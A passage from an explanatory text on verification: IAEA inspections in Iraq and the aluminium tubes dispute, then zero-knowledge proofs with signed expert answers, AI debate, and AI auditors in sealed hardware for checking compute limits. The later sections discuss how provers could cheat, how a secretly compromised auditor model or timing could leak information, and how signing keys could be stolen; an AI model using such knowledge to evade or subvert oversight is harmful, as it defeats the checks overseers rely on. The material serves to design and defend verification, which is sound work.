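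The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter uranium-235 separates from the rest. A second team went to find them but was refused entry to a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. At another camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

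In July, Iraq admitted to work on three enrichment methods and declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium. The IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, so Iraq had declared about 40 significant quantities. None of this uranium had been counted in B, I, R or E, so it could not affect MUF. Similarly, a hidden training run does not affect a proof about a declared one.

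### From facilities to the whole state

Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq office, says the whole international community had been mistaken to assume that states would keep their promises and that inspectors needed only to check declarations. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which aimed to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. The reform led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements with the IAEA.

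States that accept the protocol must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places and take dust samples that may reveal traces of enrichment. Baute argues that with these powers in 1991, inspectors would have prevented Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. The protocol would have helped less with a facility far from any declared site, unless other information had led inspectors there.

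Since 1999 the IAEA has drawn a "broader conclusion" about some states with both agreements: that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. It must find no indications of three things:

- diversion of declared material
- undeclared production or processing at declared facilities
- undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country

Accounting helps with the first two. For the third, analysts combine inspection results with trade records, satellite images, scientific publications and other information. They also map the technically plausible ways the state could obtain one significant quantity, such as diverting spent fuel, extracting its plutonium and converting that to metal at a secret plant. They can then look for signs of each step. The method is systematic, but somebody still has to judge whether an odd purchase or a new building is an indication. Finding no indications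 also doesn't establish that nothing is hidden, just as failing to find a dangerous capability in tests doesn't establish that an AI system lacks it.

### Rockets or centrifuges

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In 2001, American and Australian intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. Jordan seized the first shipment of about 2,000.

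UN sanctions prohibited the purchase whatever the tubes were for, so Iraq had clearly broken a rule. But governments wanted to know whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The tubes might be made into rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Iraq said they were casings for short-range artillery rockets.

Albright (2003), in *Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes*, gives the dimensions of the tubes and of the objects they might have become.

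| Object | Length (mm) | Outer diameter (mm) | Wall thickness (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq tried to buy | 900 | 81 | 3.3 |
| Tubes Iraq had declared for its rockets | 900 | 81 | 3.3 |
| Zippe-type centrifuge rotor of the same diameter | Under about 400 | 81 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Beams-type centrifuge rotor, 1940s | 1,016 | About 91 | 6.3 |

The tubes matched the rockets exactly, but that did not settle what Iraq intended. All the American agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, since an engineer could cut each one to less than half its length and shave down the wall. Iraq might also have ordered rocket-sized tubes to disguise their purpose. CIA contractors spun some tubes to see whether they were strong enough. The agencies argued over the results, but even an undisputed success would not have shown that Iraq planned to use the tubes in centrifuges.

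### Following the evidence

Inspections resumed on November 27, 2002. The IAEA already had a lead in its files. After the Gulf War, Iraq had declared 160,000 tubes of the same size. About 50,000 remained in 1998, so inspectors needed to know why Iraq wanted more. They visited the rocket factories and stores, took samples and read production records.

The old tubes had no protective coating and had corroded after years outdoors. Iraq had salvaged fewer than 20,000. It had made about 13,000 rockets from them and had some 7,000 good tubes left, less than a year's supply at its rate of about 10,000 rockets a year. Iraq placed the new order because it was running short, and it wanted the new tubes coated because the old ones had corroded.

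The tolerances, the amounts by which a tube's dimensions could differ from the specification, remained unexplained. Iraq had asked for much greater precision than in the 1980s, which the CIA considered excessive for a rocket. Inspectors compared five versions of the order and found that the requirements had not tightened steadily. The allowed variation in wall thickness was a tenth of the 1980s figure in one version but a fifth of it in later ones. Minutes showed that several committees had studied the troubled rocket project and changed the specifications each time.

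The inspectors then found and questioned the engineer who had set the tolerances. He said that a rocket had stuck in its launcher and blown up during a test, and that he also wanted the rockets to fly more accurately. Tighter tolerances added a few dollars to the price of each tube, and he was not responsible for the budget.

Iraq could have coached him, so his account needed support from other sources. Inspectors had obtained some of the documents during unannounced visits. They also searched the Baghdad office of a trading company that had tried to buy the tubes. Its owner had used a code name, but he had sent the exact specifications abroad by ordinary fax. Before 1991, by contrast, Iraq had worked hard to hide its purchases for centrifuges. The owner said he had been under far more pressure to complete a plant for ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel, than to buy the tubes.

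Inspectors also considered what else they should find if the tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA thought Iraq would need 25,000 centrifuges to make enough uranium for two bombs a year. Albright points out that these would require 25,000 upper bearings, 25,000 lower bearings and 50,000 end caps. Nobody found signs that Iraq was buying such parts. The IAEA found that magnets Iraq had bought were used in missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones. It also asked centrifuge specialists from four countries whether Iraq could have adapted the tubes.

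Interviews were the weakest part of the evidence. The first people the IAEA asked to interview alone refused to speak without an Iraqi official present, and others insisted on taping the conversation and keeping the tape. No one agreed to a private, unrecorded interview until the last days before the March report, when two people did.

### What the inspectors reported

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, presented *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* to the Security Council on January 27, 2003. He described the tubes as consistent with rockets and unsuitable for centrifuges unless Iraq modified them, but said the investigation was continuing.

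By March 7 the agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. ElBaradei reported in the IAEA's March update to *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the purchases were "not likely to have been related to the manufacture of centrifuges". He considered it highly unlikely that Iraq could have redesigned the tubes for that purpose. Inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but he promised to keep investigating.

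He also reported that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Inspectors had compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government. One document referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. A program could have caught that mistake, but American agencies had not properly examined the documents before relying on reports based on them.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that the tubes were best explained by the rocket programme and that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The team also found that Iraq had been accepting lower-quality local tubes for its rockets while trying to buy better ones abroad. It attributed this discrepancy largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior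 officials, since some engineers had tightened specifications to look as if they were solving problems.

After the invasion, Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge programme before 1991, revealed that he had hidden about 200 design drawings, 180 reports and several key components. Inspectors had suspected that such a collection existed but had not found it. Obeidi said that he had not restarted the programme and would not have chosen aluminium rotors, because they would have required too many centrifuges. The IAEA was therefore right about the tubes and right that Iraq had no active programme, although Iraq still had material that could have helped restart one.

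### Why American agencies disagreed

In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that the tubes were compelling evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's main centrifuge experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were more likely for rockets. The agencies settled on a joint position by majority, and few of them had centrifuge expertise.

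Some of the errors were technical. Army specialists said the tubes were poor choices for rockets, but they did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency declined because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. The agencies also treated the price of up to $17.50 per tube as a sign of unusual importance, although an American manufacturer had quoted $19.27. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* concludes that the Department of Energy's technical analysis was right but that its analysts were effectively shut out.

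More seriously, analysts explained away evidence against their theory. Iraq had concealed a large programme before 1991, and the analysts did not want to be fooled again, so they dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. Some took the supposed cover story as further evidence of a nuclear purpose.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if centrifuges) / P(evidence if rockets)

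Suppose an analyst starts out 90% sure that the tubes are for centrifuges, or odds of 9 to 1. Three independent pieces of evidence, each five times as likely if the tubes are for rockets, reduce the odds to 9 to 125, or a probability of about 7%. A second analyst also starts at 90% but thinks a skilled deceiver would have produced exactly the same evidence, so each piece is equally likely whether the tubes are for centrifuges or rockets. That analyst stays 90% sure, however much of this evidence arrives.

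Some suspicion was reasonable because many of the documents came from the Iraqi government. But Iraq could not have staged the IAEA's own records from the 1990s. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, a Senate committee found in 2004 that the information already available to the agencies had pointed to rockets.

The inspectors had better access than the intelligence agencies, which had nobody in the rocket factories. Access does not fully explain why the inspectors judged the tubes correctly, because the Department of Energy did so too, from a distance. However, the department wrongly agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, relying partly on the reports about uranium from Africa. Expert follow-up established what the tubes were for, which no measurement of them could. But the Security Council could not have known which experts to believe from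 their verdicts alone. The inspectors also provided records, samples and named alternative explanations that others could check.

### Judging states differently

Because such errors are possible, it matters how the IAEA reaches conclusions about whole states. In a 2013 report, it described plans to extend its "state-level concept", under which it designs a separate inspection plan for each state. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, writes that the report met "a decidedly vitriolic response".

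Critics feared that officials would make subjective judgments and inspect some states more heavily for political reasons. The older criteria had based inspections on the type of facility and the quantity and type of material, so similar facilities received similar treatment. Some governments also thought the agency had not explained how it would stay within its legal powers. Delegates at the agency's 2014 General Conference debated what the primary basis for its conclusions should be (IAEA, 2014).

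The IAEA replied in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that the concept gave it no new rights and placed no new obligations on states. It said officials would consider only six listed factors, including the state's technical capabilities, its accounting system and its cooperation with inspectors. The agency says that it assesses these factors objectively from facts, and that it does not judge a state's intentions when it analyses possible routes to a bomb. By 2016 it had updated its plans for 53 states, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security.

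This is a good answer to the charge of unlimited discretion, because a fixed list makes it harder to inspect a country more heavily just because it is unpopular. Officials still have to use judgment, since two of them can agree that a report arrived late and disagree about how much weight to give that when judging cooperation. Another drawback is that inspecting all similar facilities equally takes a lot of time in open countries with large nuclear industries. Publishing the reasons for each plan would let states compare their treatment, but it might also show a cheater where inspectors were not looking.

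Some of the inequality comes from the agreements themselves, so a better method of analysis cannot remove it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 about the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states covered only material in selected facilities.

### How much doubt to accept

Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and a 1963 dispute over a nuclear test ban shows why inspectors cannot decide this for them. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have needed to visit the sites of some events. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while the United States wanted seven. More visits would have given more assurance but also more opportunities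 to spy.

Suppose the Soviet Union had 50 ambiguous events a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors visited events at random. They would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test with three visits and a 55% chance with seven. Better seismometers would raise both figures by ruling out more earthquakes. But no calculation could establish whether 28% was enough to deter cheating or 55% was worth the extra exposure.

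Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so compromising on five might not have produced a deal. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have required the inspections.

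The same choice would arise under the agreement Daley considers for AI, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size. He proposes that the two countries agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. He also warns that domestic opponents could use any remaining uncertainty to demand more access, which the other side might refuse for fear of losing its secrets.

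## Human judgments signed and used inside a proof

The inspectors in Iraq could support their verdict on the tubes with records and samples that others could examine. In some audits, only the expert may see the evidence, so the verifier receives only a conclusion. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (October 2026), the cryptographers Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız show that a proof can't in general make such a conclusion trustworthy, but that it can if the expert signs each answer.

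One example is an assessment of whether a worker is fit for duty. Suppose an AI system reads the worker's medical file, asks a physician questions about it, such as whether an old heart condition is stable, and then applies the employer's published rules. The employer wants to know that the system followed the rules and used the physician's real answers, but the worker does not want the employer to see the file.

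### Computations that consult an oracle

For an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, somebody has to spell out every step of the calculation, and nobody can do that for a physician's judgment. Cryptographers instead treat the physician as an oracle, an outside source that answers questions without showing how it reaches the answers. A program that consults one is an oracle-aided computation, and the claim to prove is:

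Cᴼ(x, w) = 1

C is the agreed program and O is the oracle. The public input x contains the employer's rules, and the witness w is the medical file. A database or a laboratory experiment can also be an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that results about interactive proofs must extend to oracles to be relevant to AI safety.

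Much of the research on such proofs has tried to save the expert's time, so that a verifier could check a computation that asked the oracle 1,000 questions by repeating only a few of them. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no method can do this for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, a dishonest prover needs to falsify only one, and a verifier who repeats 100 of the 1,000 questions has a 10% chance of noticing.

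Chen and colleagues therefore limit one of their methods to robust computations, in which a few wrong answers cannot change the result. They consider this a natural condition for human judgment, which is error-prone. A designer can make a computation robust by rephrasing each question several times, or by asking several people and taking the majority view. If a false result requires at least 10% of the answers to be wrong, a verifier who repeats 50 randomly chosen questions has only a 0.5% chance of finding no wrong answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) makes these protocols more efficient. Another method from Chen and colleagues needs only one question, but it requires the oracle's answers to follow a simple polynomial, which engineers can arrange for a database but not for a physician.

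None of this keeps the medical file private, because the verifier still puts some of the questions to the oracle and so has to know what they are. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız therefore ask whether privacy is possible if the verifier can take as long as the original computation, or much longer.

### The impossibility theorem

The negative result is a theorem that some computations with access to a random oracle have no zero-knowledge proof. A random oracle is an idealised source that gives every possible question a random answer and repeats that answer whenever anyone asks again.

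The hard computation, from Barbara and colleagues, uses a table with 2ᵐ rows and m columns. Each entry is a random 0 or 1, and anyone can query the oracle for any entry. The prover claims to know a row of all zeros, and that row's number is the witness. Checking a witness takes only m queries, but finding one without help means searching an enormous table.

A given row is all zeros with probability 1/2ᵐ, so the chance that the table has no such row is

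(1 − 1/2ᵐ)^(2ᵐ) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

The middle column below shows a small table with m = 3 and no all-zero row. In the right-hand column, somebody has overwritten row 101 with zeros.

| Row | Real table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 101 |
| 001 | 011 | 011 |
| 010 | 110 | 110 |
| 011 | 001 | 001 |
| 100 | 111 | 111 |
| 101 | 010 | **000** |
| 110 | 100 | 100 |
| 111 | 011 | 011 |

Suppose the oracle holds the real table, so the prover's claim is false. A dishonest prover picks a row at random, in this case 101, and pretends that it contains zeros. From then on, the prover acts exactly as an honest prover would if the altered table were real. The verifier should reject this prover. If the oracle did hold the altered table, the claim would be true and the verifier should accept.

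The two tables differ only in row 101. A verifier who never reads that row gets the same answers from the oracle and the same messages from the prover in both cases, so it reaches the same decision in both, and that decision is wrong in one of them. A verifier who is nearly always right must therefore nearly always read row 101 when the claim is true.

The verifier has to name a row to read it. With m = 100 there are about 10³⁰ rows, so a verifier who asked a billion questions would have about a 1 in 10²¹ chance of guessing the right one. A verifier who does read the right row must therefore have learned it from the prover's messages. Anyone who sees the verifier's list of questions can look up each row on it and find the secret, which is the row with only zeros.

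This argument works only if an honest prover can handle the altered table. Planting one row of zeros in a random table that has none gives a typical table with exactly one such row. About 37% of all random tables have exactly one, so a general proof method has to work for them.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız express the result as a limit on three error rates:

c + s + r ≥ (1 − 1/2ᵐ)^(2ᵐ)

Here c is the chance that an honest prover fails to convince the verifier, s is the chance that a dishonest one succeeds, and r is the chance that somebody with the verifier's information can recover a witness. A good private proof would bring all three close to zero. If c and s are both 1%, r is at least 35%. Those recoveries all occur in tables with exactly one all-zero row, so in such tables somebody with the verifier's information can recover a witness about 95% of the time.

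The prover and verifier may take far longer than the computation, for example m¹⁰ steps instead of m. The theorem does not cover a verifier with time for 2ᵐ steps, who could read the whole table and find the secret without a prover.

In the employer's case, each row would be a possible medical file and each column a question for the physician, with 0 meaning "no concern". The worker claims to have a file that raises no concerns. The employer can confirm the physician's answers only by asking about that file, so the employer needs the file.

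### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate, in which a second AI system argues against the first in front of a verifier. This can save the verifier a lot of work, because the opponent can point to a single false answer for the verifier to check. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful.

A second system doesn't restore privacy. If both systems have the medical file, a dishonest one can send it to the employer. If only the prover has it, the opponent and the employer might combine what they learn.

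Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız rule out the second arrangement by treating the opponent and the verifier as one party. This combined verifier runs the opponent's program in private, exchanges messages with the prover, and then decides as the original verifier would. Any private debate would therefore give a private proof with a single prover, which the theorem already excludes. The argument applies only if the honest opponent runs in a reasonable time, because otherwise the combined verifier would be too slow for the theorem to cover.

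### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem shows that no method works for every oracle-aided computation, but a particular audit question may still have a private proof.

The questions for the oracle might not be secret. If the AI system asks the physician the same general questions for every worker, such as whether a certain drug causes drowsiness, the employer can repeat them without learning anything about any one worker. The table is a hard case because the question itself is secret.

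A physician's answers also follow patterns, unlike a random oracle's. If the employer and the worker can agree on a checklist that matches the physician's judgment closely enough, a program can apply it to the file, and an ordinary zero-knowledge proof is enough. But the checklist may fail on the unusual cases that people want a physician for.

The theorem also assumes that the verifier must write a question down to ask it. A weapons inspector using the bubble-detector protocol does not have to, because the detectors respond to the warhead itself. Similarly, the employer could pass a sealed envelope to the physician. In both cases, the verifier can ask about something without knowing what it is, which the random oracle does not allow.

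### How signatures make a private proof possible

An oracle can digitally sign its answers so that anyone can check that they came from it without asking it again. The oracle keeps its signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key, vk, for checking its signatures. When it receives a question q, it returns the answer a and a signature σ on the pair (q, a).

The worker could now send the employer every question, answer and signature. This would be convincing, but the questions contain medical details. The worker instead keeps the list and proves in zero knowledge that it exists. The proof establishes that the worker has a file w and a list of signed answers for which:

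- the agreed program, run on w with those answers, returns "fit"
- Verify(vk, (qᵢ, aᵢ), σᵢ) = 1 for every item i on the list

Both conditions are ordinary calculations. The program no longer consults the physician, because the answers are already on the list.

Signatures also defeat the dishonest prover in the table argument. That prover pretended that row 101 contained zeros. The oracle never signed those zeros, so the prover would now have to forge the oracle's signatures on them.

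Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız prove that this works for every oracle-aided computation of the kind in the theorem, assuming only that collision-resistant hash functions exist. These functions turn data into short fingerprints, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The verifier contacts the oracle only to get its verification key, and the time needed to check the proof grows very slowly with the length of the computation. In a single round of their basic version, a cheating prover may succeed with probability about 3/4. Repeating it 128 times reduces the probability to about 1 in 10¹⁶. They chose this version for its simplicity and say that newer proof systems would make the method efficient in practice.

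The idea of a signing oracle dates back to at least 2010, when Chiesa and Tromer's *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* proposed giving every participant in a shared computation a small device that signs its inputs. They wanted each proof to build on earlier ones, and their construction did not hide the data.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, worked independently on signed answers and focused on short proofs rather than secrecy. Any number of auditors can check their proofs, even after the oracle is no longer available, and the prover can extend a proof as the computation continues. Without signatures, their method works only for robust computations, and the verifier needs a secret key to hide which answers it will check, because a prover who knew could falsify the others.

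Engineers already use a similar combination for identity documents. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes work by Google and Microsoft that adds zero-knowledge proofs to credentials with standard signatures. With such a system, a person could prove that a signed identity document gives their age as over 18 without showing the document.

### A signed inspector's verdict

The same method could help with a compute limit on whole projects, where someone has to judge which training runs belong to the same project. Suppose the limit is 10 units per project, where a unit is 10²⁵ operations, and a developer has done four runs.

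| Run | Operations (units) | Project, according to the inspector | Project total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 6 | First | 9 |
| F | 3 | First | 9 |
| G | 5 | Second | 7 |
| H | 2 | Second | 7 |

The developer could prove compliance in four steps:

1. **Commit.** The developer publishes a commitment to the records of each run, including its operation count and planning documents.
2. **Inspect.** An inspector checks that the records match the commitments. For each of the six possible pairs of runs, the inspector then reads the plans and decides whether the two runs belong to the same project.
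3. **Sign.** The inspector signs six statements. Each contains the exact question, the commitments for the two runs, the answer and the date.
4. **Prove.** The developer proves that it has records matching the commitments and a valid signed answer for every pair. It also proves that no project exceeds 10 units when a program groups the runs according to those answers.

The verifier learns that every project is within the limit, but does not learn the operation counts, the plans or which runs belong together. If the inspector had decided that G was part of the same project as E, all four runs would have formed one project of 16 units and the developer could not have produced the proof.

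Each signed statement has to name the commitments. If it said only "these two runs are separate", the developer could reuse it for a different pair. The employer faces a similar problem, because a worker could show the physician a healthier person's file. The physician, or the hospital that created the file, would have to sign a statement identifying whose file it is.

The inspector could more simply read everything and sign one statement that the developer complies. For a single question this works just as well, and physicians already write notes that say only that a patient is fit for work. A proof becomes useful when the result combines several judgments. Different inspectors could each judge one pair of runs, so that none of them had to see all the developer's plans. If the parties later lowered the limit to 9.5 units, the developer could also reuse the signed answers in a new proof without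 another inspection.

### What it means to trust the signer

The signer needs to see the data even though the verifier doesn't. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız say that the signer must sign only correct answers and keep both the signing key and the questions private. The proof cannot establish that the signer meets these conditions. If a bribed inspector signs a false verdict, the signature is still valid, and because the proof hides the records, the verifier cannot see that they contradict the verdict.

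The signer must also be competent. In the mathematics, an oracle is a function that always gives the same answer to the same question, and that answer is correct by definition. Real experts can disagree widely, even about whether someone is fit to work. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* reports two studies, of 30 and 40 people applying for disability benefits. One psychiatrist interviewed each applicant on camera, three others watched the recording, and all four independently estimated how much the applicant could work. The reliability of the estimates, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.43 in the first study and 0.44 in the second, although the psychiatrists in the second had received more intensive training. A later analysis, *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, calls the agreement "unacceptably low".

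All four psychiatrists could have validly signed their estimates, and an applicant could then build a proof on the most favourable one without disclosing the other three. A developer could do the same with inspectors. If each inspector has a 20% chance of wrongly judging two runs to be separate, a developer who asks five inspectors, each judging independently, has a 67% chance of getting at least one wrong verdict in its favour.

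The rule could instead require the average of a fixed number of estimates, and the proof could calculate that average without revealing the individual estimates. If one estimate has a reliability of 0.44 and the psychiatrists' errors are independent, the average of four has a reliability of about 0.76. Averaging would not correct a bias that all the psychiatrists share.

Control of the signing key matters as much as honesty, because anyone who steals the key can sign whatever verdicts they like, and a zero-knowledge proof would hide the forged ones. The inspectors' organisation could reduce this risk by publishing a numbered commitment to each verdict at signing. Every proof would then have to show that its verdicts are on the public list, and inspectors could check the list for entries they did not make. If the proof also had to account for every verdict on a given question, the developer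 could not leave out the unfavourable ones.

Requiring several signatures protects against a single corrupt inspector but exposes the data to more people. Suppose each inspector independently has a 5% chance of being someone who would sign a false verdict and a 5% chance of leaking secrets. If a proof needs matching verdicts from three inspectors, the chance that all three would sign a false one is 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one leaks is about 14%. Two rival states might still insist on at least two signatures, so that each side has a signer it trusts. The developer would then have to show its plans to a person chosen by its rival, unless both sides accepted an AI system as the signer.

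## An AI auditor in sealed hardware

A human expert who signs a verdict has to see the secret data and will remember it. An AI system could read the same data and give a one-word answer, and its operators could then erase its memory. If it ran in a trusted execution environment, both sides could also check that the system reading the data was the one they had agreed on.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) explains why forgetting is valuable, using the example of an inventor who wants to sell an idea. A buyer who has seen the idea can take it without paying, so the inventor reveals nothing. If both sides instead send AI agents into sealed hardware, the agents can discuss the idea in full and release only the agreed result. A state that has to show its training plans to a rival faces much the same problem.

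### Trusted Capable Model Environments

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a general design called a Trusted Capable Model Environment. In one example, a regulator wants to check how a company protects its customers' data. The two sides agree on a model, a prompt, the material the model may read and the answers it may give, in this case only YES or NO. The prompt tells the model to answer YES only if the company stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. Nobody has to define "endanger" in code, because the model interprets the word.

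The design has three requirements:

- The model retains nothing between uses.
- Information enters and leaves only by agreed routes, and each side can verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force.
- The model is trustworthy and capable enough for the task.

In early 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered all three only partly achievable. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, for instance, had no mechanism to guarantee that they kept no state, so operators might have to cut the power between uses. Cankaya describes a stronger way to clear a computer, in which an operator fills all its memory with incompressible random data, then asks for the contents of random positions. If the answers are correct and the computer can't fetch them from elsewhere, its memory has no room for anything else. This takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of servers and hours for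 their solid-state drives.

The second requirement is easier to meet, since a simple filter can block every output except YES and NO. Capability was the weak point in 2025. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small 2024 model, to check whether a graph's colouring obeyed a simple rule, it was right only 35% of the time. It did better at writing code to check the rule than at checking it directly. Models have improved greatly since then, but an auditor should still write and run a program for any part of a question that is precise enough to check with code.

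Shumailov and colleagues accept that their guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones, and think part of the difference is permanent. A zero-knowledge proof shows that an exact function was computed correctly. Everyday language is imprecise, so "endanger customers" may not refer to an exact function, and if it doesn't, nobody can prove that a model applied it correctly.

### Agentic Witnessing

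*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a working prototype with three agents. The verifier's agent takes a broad question, such as whether some software matches its description, and breaks it into narrow ones. The auditor, a language-model agent designed to run in sealed hardware, investigates and answers each one. The prover's agent lets the auditor list, read and search the private files. The verifier's agent chooses each question based on earlier answers, but never sees a file or an explanation.

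A session works as follows:

1. **Fix the data.** The prover computes a fingerprint of every file and one fingerprint of the whole list. It also signs a ticket that limits the session, for example to 40 questions and 50 file requests per question.
2. **Identify the auditor.** The sealed hardware signs a statement of the code it has loaded, which both sides compare with the published version.
3. **Investigate.** The auditor requests files and checks each one against its fingerprint. If a file has changed, the audit stops.
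4. **Answer.** The auditor returns true, false, unsure or error. A filter blocks anything else.
5. **Sign.** The verifier receives a signed certificate for each answer. At the end, the auditor writes a full report of its reasoning, encrypted so that only the prover can read it.

The auditor and the prover each keep a running record of the investigation, called a hash chain:

H₀ = hash(fingerprint of the files, ticket)

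Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the auditor's i-th request and aᵢ is the prover's reply. Because each value depends on the one before, altering any request or reply would change every later value. Before the auditor issues a certificate, the prover must sign the latest value, so it can't later deny what it showed.

Choosing one of four answers conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. A verifier would need at least 128 questions to extract a 256-bit encryption key. The bound holds even if the auditor's model is secretly designed to help the verifier, because the filter releases only one of four answers to each question.

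However, the bound applies to one session. Four sessions could reveal 320 bits, so the prover must also limit how many sessions it allows. The time an answer takes could also carry information. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not implement this. A 40-question audit would then last over 13 hours. Since even a few bits can matter if the question is well chosen, he suggests letting the prover approve each question first.

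The fingerprints show that the files stayed the same during the audit, but not that the prover uses those files. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy for software. The auditor's certificate includes the fingerprint of the code it inspected, and the sealed hardware that later runs the code reports a fingerprint too. If the two match, users know that the verdict applies to the program they are using.

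### A trial on the code of 21 papers

Rowstron tested the system on public code from 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The auditor used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to answer five broad questions for each paper. Rowstron then repeated the test after giving the verifier's agent a different paper, chosen at random. The answers to the first two questions should have become "no", while the answers to the other three, which concern only the code, should have stayed the same.

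| Question | Correct paper | Wrong paper | Unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no | |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from the code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | |
| Does the code seem complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
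| Is all the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

The system did well on the first two questions. With the correct papers it gave five unexpected answers, which seemed right when Rowstron checked them. One project, for example, lacked the experiment scripts that its paper described. Rejecting a random paper is an easy test, because a random paper describes a completely different system. A harder test arose when Rowstron used the system to audit a draft of his own paper. The system detected that the draft described a limit on the number of questions that was not yet in the code.

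On the other three questions, 18 of 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron reports less than 20%, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. He thinks most of the changes were in borderline cases and suggests asking for probabilities.

He also gave the same questions to Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files. It disagreed with 11 answers, all on the last three questions. Its agreement on the others is weaker support than a person's agreement would be, because both systems used the same Gemini model. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand.

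The auditor found that a project called StreamBox did not implement its paper, but later described the same code as complete. Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty skeletons. The auditor kept no memory from one broad question to the next, so it could not use its earlier finding. Keeping the memory until the end of the audit and then erasing it would avoid this problem.

The trial tested the auditor's judgment but not the system's secrecy. Rowstron's computer lacked the security features needed, so he simulated the sealed hardware, and the auditor sent the files out to Google's model. A small model inside the hardware would have kept the files private but would probably have made more mistakes. Running a large model in sealed hardware has become more practical. *Conditional Recall* (2025) puts the slowdown on Nvidia's sealed graphics chips at no more than 7%, and *Enforcing Accountable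 Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a Microsoft service of this kind and similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Examining old records again

Cankaya's design collects evidence separately from evaluating it, so the verifier can re-examine old records with better software. A cheater therefore has to fool today's auditor and predict what future auditors will miss.

A later audit of the same records can change whether cheating is worthwhile. Suppose a state gains 10 units from a violation and loses 50 if caught. If today's auditor has a 15% chance of catching the violation, the expected loss is 7.5 units and cheating is worthwhile. If a later auditor has an independent 20% chance of finding it, the combined chance is 32% and the expected loss is 16 units, which exceeds the gain.

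The software for such inspections is at an early stage. Cankaya cites a prototype by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's Claude reads measurements such as a chip's power draw and memory use. Claude then judges whether the chip is training a model, gives a confidence level and lists the signals it relied on. Cankaya leaves the choice of auditor open because his evaluation computers can run any program.

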